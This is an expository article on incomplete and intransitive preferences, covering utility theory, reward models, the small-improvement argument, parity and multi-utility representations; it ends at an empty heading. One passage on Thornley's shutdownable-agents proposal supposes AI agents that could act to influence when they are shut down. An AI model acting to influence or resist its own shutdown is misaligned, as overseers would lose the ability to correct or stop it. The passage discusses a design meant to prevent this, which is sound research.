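# Incomplete and intransitive preferences in AI decision making

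## What complete and transitive preferences are, and why models of choice assume them

Incomplete and intransitive preferences do not fit into a single ranking from best to worst. An agent (a person, a group or a machine that makes choices) has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards the two as equally good. Its preferences are intransitive if, for example, it prefers x to y and y to z but does not prefer x to z. Standard models of choice in economics, statistics and artificial intelligence exclude both patterns by assuming that the agent can rank every pair of options and that these rankings fit into one order. This lets a modeller represent the agent's preferences with one number per option, which economists call utility and machine learning researchers usually call reward.

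### Preference relations and weak orders

A traveller must choose between a train, a plane and a bus. The traveller's preference relation is the set of all ordered pairs (x, y) for which the traveller ranks x at least as high as y. If the traveller ranks the train first, the plane second and the bus last, the relation contains (train, plane), (train, bus) and (plane, bus), plus each option paired with itself.

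The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. The traveller strictly prefers x to y when the relation contains (x, y) but not (y, x), and is indifferent between them when it contains both. If the traveller came to regard the plane and the bus as exactly equal, the relation would also contain (bus, plane).

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z. A preference relation with both properties is called a weak order, and it may contain ties.

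Completeness and transitivity together rule out most of the preference relations the traveller could have. Each of the three pairs can be in one of four states: a preference one way, a preference the other way, indifference, or no ranking. That makes 64 possible relations. Completeness removes the fourth state and leaves 27, and transitivity cuts those to 13.

Transitivity rules out preference cycles. The traveller might prefer the train to the plane for comfort, the plane to the bus for speed, and the bus to the train for its price. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. The traveller might prefer both the train and the plane to the bus, but neither prefer one of the two to the other nor be indifferent between them, because the train offers comfort and the plane saves time. A small discount shows how a gap differs from indifference. If the train fare fell by five euros, the traveller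 would prefer the cheaper train to the original one, but may still not prefer it to the plane. If the traveller had been indifferent between the original train and the plane, they would prefer the cheaper train to the plane.

### From an order to a number

Counting can turn a weak order on a finite set into numbers. Each option x gets a score u(x), which is the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. The train scores 3, the plane 2 and the bus 1. If the plane and the bus tie, both score 2 and the train still scores 3.

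The method works for every finite weak order. Suppose the traveller ranks x at least as high as y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is at least as large as y's. Now suppose the traveller does not rank x at least as high as y. By completeness, the traveller ranks y at least as high as x, so y's count includes everything in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count does not, so y's count is larger. Therefore u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the traveller ranks x at least as high as y.

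The converse holds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the full theorem: on a finite set, a utility function represents a preference relation if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. A cycle would need u(train) > u(plane) > u(bus) > u(train), which makes a number greater than itself. A gap fails because any two real numbers compare. If u(train) and u(plane) differ, the scores show a preference that the traveller does not have. If they are equal, the scores show a tie, and then the discounted train, which must score above the original one, also scores above the plane. A single number can still respect every preference the traveller does have, but it adds rankings the traveller never made. (A set of utility functions, read as a ranking only where all of them agree, avoids this.)

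With infinitely many options, even a weak order may have no utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954. A traveller has preferences of this kind if she compares trips by safety and uses price only to break exact ties, where both vary continuously. A utility function would have to assign each level of safety its own interval on the number line. There are uncountably many levels of safety, but the line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

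### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utilities obtained by counting show only the order of outcomes, so averaging them is meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second average becomes 5 and overtakes the first. An agent that faces risk therefore needs a utility in which the sizes of the differences between outcomes are also meaningful.

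The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found conditions that supply one, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their objects of preference are lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. In the form now usual there are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, the agent ranks L at least as high as M, or M at least as high as L.
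- Transitivity: if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, it ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then for some probability p it is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: for any N and any p above zero, the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when it ranks pL + (1 − p)N at least as high as pM + (1 − p)N.

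An agent that satisfies all four conditions has a utility function u such that it ranks L at least as high as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as great as M's. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

*Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, derives utility from a slightly longer list of axioms. The utility of an outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the traveller likes the train best and the bus least, the train has a utility of 1 and the bus 0. If the traveller is indifferent between the plane and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the train and a 30 per cent chance of the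 bus, the plane has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of the plane or the bus then has a utility of 0.35, so the traveller should prefer a 40 per cent chance of the train and a 60 per cent chance of the bus, which has a utility of 0.40.

This construction depends on completeness. As p rises from 0 to 1, the traveller goes from preferring the plane to preferring the lottery. The textbook's proof relies on the traveller being able to rank the two at every value of p, so that the switch happens at a single point. A traveller with incomplete preferences might prefer the plane whenever p is below 0.6 and the lottery whenever it is above 0.8, but have no ranking in between, so no single number would be the utility of the plane.

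Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. His first postulate, P1, is that these preferences form a "simple ordering", his name for a weak order.

### Why modellers want a weak order

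Savage proved from P1 alone that any finite set of acts contains at least one to which the person prefers no other, and he took the theory to imply that the person will decide on such an act. An infinite set may contain no such act. For example, someone free to name any income below $100,000 has no best choice, since a slightly higher one is always available.

Without a weak order, "best" can mean two things. An option is optimal if the agent ranks it at least as high as every alternative, and maximal if the agent prefers no alternative to it. The traveller with a gap between train and plane has two maximal options but no optimal one, and the traveller with the cycle has no maximal option. An optimal option can be guaranteed without full transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that every finite menu has one if preferences are complete and contain no cycle of strict preferences.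 Full transitivity also rules out a kind of inconsistency between menus. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between train and plane, and between plane and bus, but prefers the train to the bus. Offered only the plane and the bus, the traveller will accept either. If the train is added, the plane remains acceptable but the bus does not, though nothing about the plane or the bus has changed.

A second attraction is computational. Once preferences are a number, choosing becomes maximising, and the whole apparatus of constrained optimisation applies.

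The last reason for assuming complete and transitive preferences is that they make it possible to predict a person's answers to questions they were never asked. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, too many to ask a person about. If the person's preferences are complete and transitive (a weak order), a sorting procedure recovers all the answers from fewer than 600 comparisons, because transitivity implies the rest. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes the machine-learning version, which asks a person about some pairs and then fits a model that predicts the answer for every pair. Where the person's preferences have gaps or cycles, these methods fill in preferences the person doesn't have.

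### Where the assumption enters AI

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to raise the expected value of a total such as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Every policy has one expected total, and any two totals can be compared, so the reward format imposes a weak order whether or not the designer's own goals form one. For example, a designer who trains a travel-booking agent with a reward of minus the price minus w times the hours of travel has to pick some w, and any w makes the train and the plane comparable.

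Reward models bring in the same structure by way of human comparisons. A reward model is a learned function that gives each output of an AI system one number, which then serves as the target of training. To build one for a language model, developers typically show people two answers to the same request and record which they choose. They then fit scores s with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

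P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y))))

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each option 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

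The formula assumes more than a weak order. If people choose x over y 73 per cent of the time, and y over z equally often, the formula sets the rate for x over z at 88 per cent, even if no one has compared those two. People who have no ranking of two answers but must pick one may split evenly. The model will then give the answers equal scores, as it would for a true tie, so the scores don't show that a ranking is missing. No set of scores can accurately represent comparisons that run in a cycle.

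### Choosing and ranking

*Preferences and Utility* defends completeness by arguing that an agent must act, and that by acting it explicitly or implicitly prefers one available outcome to the other. The traveller at the ticket counter, for example, makes a choice even by walking away.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on what "preference" means. Some economists use the word for a pattern in actual or hypothetical choices, an approach called revealed preference theory. Completeness then follows almost automatically if the agent always has to choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable, which helps to explain the choice. On that reading the argument fails, because the traveller may buy the train ticket after tossing a coin, or because the train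 came first on the list, and have no view about which trip is better. Peter C. Fishburn, in an expository paper on utility theory, likewise did not treat choice as the only evidence of preference or disregard what people say they prefer.

Savage falls between the camps. He wanted decisions, at least in principle, to determine preference, and he distrusted introspection. But he conceded that a single choice between two acts may not reveal a preference if the person regards them as equivalent. He proposed adding a small bonus to one act and seeing whether the person then chooses that act, though he admitted that the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

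Inferring preferences from choices can also make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose the traveller with the gap chooses the full-price train over the plane on Monday, the plane over the discounted train on Tuesday, and the discounted train over the full-price train on Wednesday. If each choice reveals a preference, the traveller's preferences form a cycle. But the choices are consistent if the traveller prefers the discounted train to the full-price train and has a gap between the plane and each train. So if we treat preferences as complete because an agent must act, they may not be transitive. The economist Michael Mandler stated this dilemma in the subtitle of a 2001 paper: "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both".

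The preferences people express also depend on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic on two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, the other partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who simply chose between them, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they saw one programme in full and supplied the missing figure that would make the other equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12 per cent of cases. Random variation would not produce a gap this large, and it is hard to say here which method, if either, reveals a ranking people already had.

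### Describing choices and correcting them

How much such findings matter depends on what the model is for. A descriptive model is meant to predict what people do, while a normative model is meant to show how they ought to choose, by some outside standard or by rules they would accept on reflection. Cailloux and Destercke give the case of a recruiter whose past decisions turn out to be biased against a social group. A good descriptive model reproduces the bias, but the recruiter wants a model that departs from the data. They note that recommender systems are usually descriptive and so inherit their users' cognitive limitations.

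Savage thought his own postulates were "crude and shallow" as a description of behavior, though useful in limited domains. He valued them for checking his own decisions, much as one uses logic to check beliefs. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable, as he would if his beliefs contradicted each other, and found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences.

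That is a reasonable explanation of why cyclic preferences look like mistakes, but it does little to justify assuming completeness, because a person who has not ranked two options has made no conflicting judgements to feel uncomfortable about. Many theorists therefore hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require it to form more. A common compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that preferences may have gaps as long as the gaps could be filled without breaking transitivity or the other requirements of rationality.

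Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked readers to accept "for the moment" an individual with a clear intuition of preference between any two events, but elsewhere in the same book they called it "very dubious" whether the idealisation behind the completeness postulate was "appropriate or even convenient". Savage considered dropping completeness, since a partial order might express the indecision that people are reluctant to call indifference. He guessed that this would be unproductive, because the theory would become much weaker and hardly more realistic, but he allowed that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the question.

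## Having no preference: how it differs from indifference and from not knowing

Savage's small-bonus test for indifference can also reveal a gap in a person's preferences. If the bonus does not settle the choice, the person had no preference but was not indifferent either. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument, and it is the best-known case for gaps in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it from a hint in Savage's 1954 book, through a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa, to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974.

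### The small-improvement argument

Take two options, x and y, and a slightly improved version of x called x+. The argument has three premises:

- The agent has no preference between x and y.
- The agent prefers x+ to x.
- The agent has no preference between x+ and y.

If the agent ranked x and y as equal, then whenever it preferred some option to x, it would also prefer that option to y. The second premise is that it prefers x+ to x, so it would also prefer x+ to y, which contradicts the third premise. Therefore the agent neither prefers one of x and y to the other nor is indifferent between them.

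Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give the example of a person who can save only one parent, either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche. The person is close to both parents and has no preference about which to save. Then the person remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims, so saving the father would bring counselling for the mother's death. The person would rather have the counselling than not, but still has no preference about which parent to save.

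Bales and colleagues count A and B as equal in value if neither is better than the other and every third thing C is better than A exactly when it is better than B, and worse than A exactly when it is worse than B. Saving the father with counselling (C) is better than saving him without it (A) but not better than saving the mother (B), so A and B are not equal.

The argument also applies when the stakes are low. In a second example from Bales and colleagues, someone is choosing between bowling and a picnic when the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. The person would prefer the picnic at the lower fare, but need not conclude that they should go bowling.

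Bales and colleagues also argue that nobody could have complete preferences, because people can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime, while their actions have infinitely many possible outcomes. This argument is less convincing, because a simple rule such as "more money is better" ranks infinitely many outcomes with very little computation. The argument is stronger where no simple rule covers the options, as with the two parents.

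The second premise is hard to dispute, since x+ is just x with something added. Most objectors dispute the other two, which are both claims that a preference is absent.

### A ranking the person does not know about

In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) defend the view that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences, though they suspect almost nobody else holds it. They think that people who report a gap in their preferences are mistaking not knowing their preference for not having one. Someone deciding between two cuisines for dinner may look inward and find neither a preference nor indifference. This doesn't show that neither exists, because common sense allows that people sometimes can't tell what they prefer.

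They believe in these hidden preferences because of how people use language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that the way people ordinarily make comparisons rules out incomparability. On hearing that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, people conclude that Kyle's is better, which would be a mistake if the two papers could be incomparable. It also seems obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good. But if careers can be incomparable, there should be some incomparable pair in which one career is good and the other isn't, and then the good one wouldn't be better. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject the arguments that rest on the principle that something good is better than something that isn't.

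To get from comparisons to preferences, Dorr and colleagues add that a person prefers x to y exactly when they like x more than y. Finnish speakers, for example, would naturally express a preference for tea over coffee by saying they like tea more. So if "likes more" has no gaps, "prefers" has none either.

They argue that the small-improvement argument fails because its premises are true by different standards. The chair of a hiring committee may call two candidates' CVs equally good, and it would be silly to object that teaching one more class would have improved either CV, because the chair is using a coarse standard. Two careers may likewise count as equal by a coarse standard, while only a fine one separates a career from the same career with a slightly higher salary. This explanation works well for CVs but is less persuasive for the two parents, because a person can keep the counselling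 in mind throughout and still have no preference about whom to save.

Dorr and colleagues' claim is about ordinary language, and they do not object to theorists who give words like "better" a new technical meaning. Thornley (2025) gives "preference" such a meaning in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, a proposal for designing AI agents. On his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. On this definition, they have a gap between pistachio and mint.

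Dorr and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to define preference by behaviour should compare degrees of disposition. A person would prefer x to y if they were more disposed to choose x, and be indifferent if they were equally disposed to choose either. This definition makes preferences complete, but it leads back to Mandler's dilemma because those preferences can be intransitive. If the ice-cream eater picks pistachio exactly half the time against each kind of mint, they count as indifferent between pistachio and each mint, even though they prefer one mint to the other.

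Not knowing one's own preference is different from not knowing enough about the options. Suppose a student thinks a career as a clarinettist could be worth anything from $10,000 a year less to $10,000 a year more to her than a career as a lawyer, with every value in that range equally likely. If the clarinettist's pay rises by $10 a year, the chance that music is the better career rises only from 50 to 50.05 per cent, so she still has almost no idea which is better. But the expected advantage of music rises from zero to $10 a year, so if she maximises expected value, she should now prefer music. Uncertainty about the careers can therefore explain why she doesn't know which is better, but not why she would still have no preference after the raise.

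### A vague ranking

Someone who knows everything about the options and about themselves may still find no definite ranking, just as there may be no definite answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's 2022 collection on incommensurability, the philosopher John Broome argues that all apparent gaps in value are cases of vagueness like this. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely is not, but some colours in between are borderline cases. Making one of these a shade redder may leave it borderline. Vagueness is therefore enough to explain why a small improvement to one option may not settle which is better.

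Broome's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Leaving would be better if the journey were safe, and staying would be better if it were almost hopeless. At risks in between, neither is definitely better. Broome treats a vague word as having several precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings, and counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on all of them. Each sharpening of "better" ranks leaving against staying, but the sharpenings disagree. So it is definitely true that leaving is better, staying is better, or the two are equal, but it is not definite which. The small-improvement argument needs the claim that neither option is better, which is stronger than the claim that neither is definitely better.

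Broome once had a general proof that nothing stronger than vagueness is possible. It relied on his collapsing principle: if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is no better than x, then y is definitely better than x. A true gap would have blurred edges, where one option is definitely not better and the other is a borderline case of being better. The principle makes every such borderline case definite, which rules out a gap with blurred edges.

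The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. When he goes on holiday, he prefers large countries to others, but beyond that he does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal rule, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

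Broome now puts more weight on a pair of choices. One day the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain and stays at home. The next day he accepts a more dangerous passage, so he ends up with something worse than what he turned down. If there is a true gap between staying and leaving, each choice was permissible, and Broome finds no satisfactory account of where the student went wrong. If the comparison is vague instead, then on every sharpening either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage. The student therefore definitely made a wrong choice, although there may be no answer to which one it was. This favours vagueness only if the student did go wrong, which a defender of gaps can deny.

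In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang rejects the appeal to vagueness. Chang argues that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding whether to call the man bald, but deciding to call the legal career "better" leaves the student as unsure as before about what to do. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is also vague, and that nobody finds it easy to decide at which cent of salary a career becomes good. Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) draws the more modest conclusion that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. That seems right, since in both cases a small improvement leaves the comparison unsettled.

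### A fourth relation

Ruth Chang accepts all three premises of the argument but does not think they show that the options are incomparable. She holds that two comparable things can be "on a par", a fourth possibility in addition to the three that most people assume are the only ones (the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal).

Chang's example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang's argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is better than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind cannot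 turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart must therefore also be comparable with the second-to-last sculptor, and so on back to Michelangelo. Since Mozart is neither better than Michelangelo, worse nor equal, Chang concludes that they are on a par.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument has the form of a classic paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable with" is vague, Chang's small steps are no more reliable than the assumption that removing one grain always leaves a heap. If it is precise, comparability may end at an exact point, and the argument assumes that it doesn't.

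This dispute makes little difference to modelling preferences, because an agent that treats x and y as on a par and one that treats them as incomparable both have a preference relation that contains neither (x, y) nor (y, x). Chang thinks the difference matters for justification, because a choice can be rational only if some positive relation holds between the options.

Two options are incommensurable in value when neither is better and they are not equally good. A person may still prefer one of them. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity as a case in which it is rationally permissible to prefer x to y and also to prefer y to x. On this analysis, two people could have firm, opposite preferences between the same two careers without either making a mistake.

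### What an observer can infer from one choice

If someone has a firm preference between x and y and acts on it, an observer who doesn't know that preference can learn it from a single choice.

If the person has a preference but doesn't know it, the choice is weaker evidence of what they prefer. Suppose such people pick the option they prefer 80 per cent of the time, and the observer starts with no idea which option that is. After one choice of x, the observer should be 80 per cent confident that the person prefers x. After three choices of x in a row, the observer should be over 98 per cent confident. More choices, or more time for the person to reflect, would reveal the preference.

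If the person's preferences are themselves incomplete, there is no ranking of x and y to discover, and choosing x shows only that the person did not prefer y. An observer who wrongly assumes a hidden preference will still end up confident of one. If the person tosses a fair coin each time, three choices in a row will be the same a quarter of the time, and the observer will then be over 98 per cent sure of a preference that does not exist.

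If the ranking is vague, we can similarly conclude only that y was not definitely better. But Broome thinks that vagueness comes in degrees, so the student should incline more towards leaving as the passage to Britain becomes safer. He thinks a true gap has no such degrees. If the student's choices shifted steadily as the passage became safer, that would be some evidence that the ranking is vague, though someone unsure of their own hidden preference would probably behave in much the same way.

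### Gaps that no improvement closes

Small changes to an option do not close a gap, but large ones often do. Thornley has no preference between mint and pistachio, with or without chocolate chips, but would choose the pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. He calls such gaps local. The gap between the two rescues is probably local too, since many people who had no preference before would save the father if doing so also saved ten strangers.

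When an agent has a global gap between two options, no improvement or worsening of either option, however large, produces a preference. Thornley wants AI agents to have global gaps between earlier and later shutdown, so that no reward could give them a reason to influence when they are shut down. He argues that if small gaps are possible, there is no reason to think gaps have a maximum size.

Convincing human examples are harder to find. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers one candidate in a case for incommensurability that does not rely on small improvements. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that people are capable of companionship only if they regard it as incommensurable with money. He rejects the view that companionship is worth more than any sum, because everyone who chose money over it would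 then be acting against reason. In his view, those who see the two as exchangeable have chosen a different kind of life, which may be fulfilling in other ways. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

Raz's example is also questionable evidence of a gap in preferences. The indignant spouse turns the money down every time, and under Thornley's definition that is a firm preference for staying. A clearer example of a global gap would be someone who might choose either option, however much money was offered.

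In *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*, Chrisoula Andreou asks whether large improvements provide a better argument than small ones. Large ones seem more promising because a little vagueness can easily obscure a ten-cent fare increase but is less likely to obscure an enormous gain. Andreou concludes that some options with both a good and a bad feature may not fit even a rough classification as good, bad or neutral overall.

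An experimenter can measure how wide a local gap is by raising a bonus step by step. But no finite series of bonuses can prove that a gap is global, because a larger bonus might still close it.

### Experiments on indecision

Cailloux and Destercke make completeness testable by building stability into their definition of preference. A person prefers *a* to *b* if they feel drawn to *a* when they see both, and this attraction lasts for a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in context. If preferences in this sense are complete, people should give the same answers when they face the same options again.

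Tversky reported in 1969 that people who repeatedly face the same two options, x and y, sometimes choose x and sometimes y. Cailloux and Destercke concede that this is not enough to prove a gap in their preferences. Someone with a complete ranking may sometimes misjudge the options, most often when they are close in value. Choices that split 60 to 40 could come from a slight preference with some noise, from a hidden preference that the person is struggling to identify, or from a gap that the person resolves by whim.

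Cailloux and Destercke put more weight on answers that shift in a predictable direction. In the polluted-beach study, Tversky and his colleagues expected the more prominent consideration, pollution, to count for more when people chose between programmes than when they matched them. They therefore predicted that people would favour the costlier programme more often when choosing, and 48 per cent did, compared with 12 per cent when matching. In a study by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two groups chose between programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read how many people each programme would save, and the other read how many would die. The numbers were equivalent, but the groups' preferences differed in a predictable way.

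If the two groups in the beach study were alike, at least 36 per cent of people would have favoured the costlier programme under one method but not the other. This is strong evidence against stable preferences, and so against completeness as Cailloux and Destercke define it. It is weaker evidence for the kind of gap that the small-improvement argument describes, because people may have a complete ranking that one of the methods distorts, or they may construct a new complete ranking each time someone asks. The researchers in these studies did not test whether slightly improving one option would change people's choices.

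In another experiment, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small cost to postpone a choice. A person who prefers one option, or is indifferent, has no reason to pay unless they expect to learn something by waiting. Paying is therefore a sign of indecision, and a more credible one than merely saying you are undecided, because it costs something. But a person might also pay for time to work out a preference they already have, as Dorr and colleagues would expect.

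Deparis and colleagues (2012) studied people who could say outright that two options were incomparable. Researchers can then distinguish reports of incomparability from reports of a tie, which they cannot do when people must pick one option, as people comparing the outputs of AI systems usually must. The hidden-preference explanation is still possible, since a person who cannot find a preference may sincerely report having none. It would be less plausible if people who had had plenty of time to think still called the options incomparable after the experimenter improved one of them.

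## Partial orders: choosing when several utility functions disagree

Someone with a gap between two options may still have to choose between them, or may face a gamble with them as prizes. A single utility function cannot represent the gap, but a set of functions can. Suppose a traveller choosing between a train, a plane and a bus cares about comfort and speed but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. A utility function that favours comfort scores the train 10, the plane 6 and the bus 1, while one that favours speed scores them 6, 10 and 1. If the traveller prefers one option to another exactly when both functions score it higher, they prefer the train and the plane to the bus and have a gap between the train and the plane. A discount on the train worth one point under both functions does not close the gap, because the function that favours speed still scores the train three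 points below the plane.

### Expected utility without completeness

Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He showed that, with finitely many outcomes, an agent who satisfies versions of the other axioms has a utility function that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent prefers L to M. The reverse does not hold, so the function alone does not show which options the agent cannot compare. It can still guide a choice, because an option with the highest expected utility is always maximal. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew another of the paper's theorems as first stated and showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if the continuity axiom is stronger.

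To recover the gaps as well, we need a set of functions. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. They proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms has a set U of utility functions such that

L is ranked at least as high as M if and only if E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in U,

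where E[u(L)] is the expected value of u under L. This is a multi-utility representation. The theorem requires the outcomes to form a compact metric space, a condition that every finite set meets.

With finitely many outcomes, the reason is geometric. Independence implies that if shifting ten percentage points of probability from the bus to the train improves one lottery, it improves every lottery that gives the bus at least a ten percent chance. The agent's ranking of L and M therefore depends only on the difference between their probabilities. The shifts that the agent considers at least neutral form a convex cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. Continuity makes the cone closed, and every closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the shifts that do not lower the expected value of one particular utility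 function. If the agent's preferences are complete, a single half-space is enough, so one utility function represents them, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Continuity matters even when preferences have no gaps. The traveller who ranks trips by safety, and uses price only to break exact ties, has preferences that no utility function can represent, and neither can any set of continuous ones. If a cheap trip and an expensive one are equally safe, the traveller prefers the cheap one, but any increase in the safety of the expensive one reverses the preference. Every function in the set would have to rank the expensive trip at least as high after any such increase, however small, and so, by continuity, with no increase at all. This contradicts the traveller's preference for the cheap trip. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) recovers ordinary multi-attribute utility from the geometry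 of cones and shows that this cannot be done for a set of preferences of this kind.

Without completeness, preferences leave more undetermined than the zero and unit of a utility function. They determine only the closed cone generated by the utility functions and the constants, so a modeller can add functions from this cone to the set, or rescale each function separately, without changing any preference. For example, adding the average of the traveller's two functions changes no preference, because an option that scores at least as high as another under both functions also does so under their average.

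This freedom is a problem for anyone who wants to choose the option with the highest average utility. With the scores above, the full-price train and the plane both average 8. Multiplying the speed function by ten leaves every preference unchanged, but the plane then averages 53 and the train 35.

### Ranked outcomes and uncertain probabilities

A partial order can also arise when the agent ranks all the outcomes but has no numerical utilities for them. Suppose the traveller would rather arrive on time than late, and late than not at all. The probabilities of these outcomes are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by bus, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by train and (0.7, 0, 0.3) by plane, which either leaves on schedule or not at all.

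One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of a result at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. The train dominates the bus because it gives a higher chance of arriving on time (0.6 against 0.5) and a higher chance of arriving at all (0.9 against 0.8). The plane gives the highest chance of arriving on time but the lowest chance of arriving at all, so it doesn't dominate the train or the bus, and neither of them dominates it. As in the small-improvement argument, the train is an improvement on the bus, but neither is ranked above or below the plane.

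Utility functions give the same ranking as stochastic dominance. Suppose arriving on time is worth 1, not arriving is worth 0, and arriving late is worth some number m in between. The expected utility is 0.5 + 0.3m for the bus, 0.6 + 0.3m for the train and 0.7 for the plane. The train is better than the bus for every m, but the plane is better than the train only if m is below 1/3, and better than the bus only if m is below 2/3. Stochastic dominance is a multi-utility ranking in which the set contains every function that puts the outcomes in order of preference.

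*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) argues that stochastic dominance could serve as a general theory of rational choice. Agents are usually uncertain about how well things will go for reasons unrelated to the choice. Tarsney shows that when this background uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value will often stochastically dominate its rival once we include the uncertainty in both. Stochastic dominance can then rank many gambles it would otherwise leave unranked, a gap that makes it seem too weak to be a general theory. He thinks such a theory would capture most of what is plausible in maximising expected value without requiring agents to pursue tiny chances of enormous payoffs. The argument still needs numerical values for the outcomes, which the traveller above does not have.

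Gaps can also come from uncertainty about probabilities. The economist Truman Bewley and the statistician Peter Walley each developed theories in which an agent has a set of probability distributions and prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Suppose the traveller thinks the chance of a rail strike is somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent, and an insurer offers a policy that pays €100 if the strike happens. Ignoring risk aversion, the traveller would buy the policy for less than €20 and sell it for more than €60. At prices in between, they have no preference. With a single probability, the two price limits would be the same.

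The range of probabilities can differ between decisions. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) sets out a theory in which an agent has no determinate preference exactly when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. The traveller might treat the chance of a strike as roughly 40 per cent when buying a sandwich for the journey, but use the whole range when deciding whether to risk missing a wedding.

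### Unbeaten options and best options

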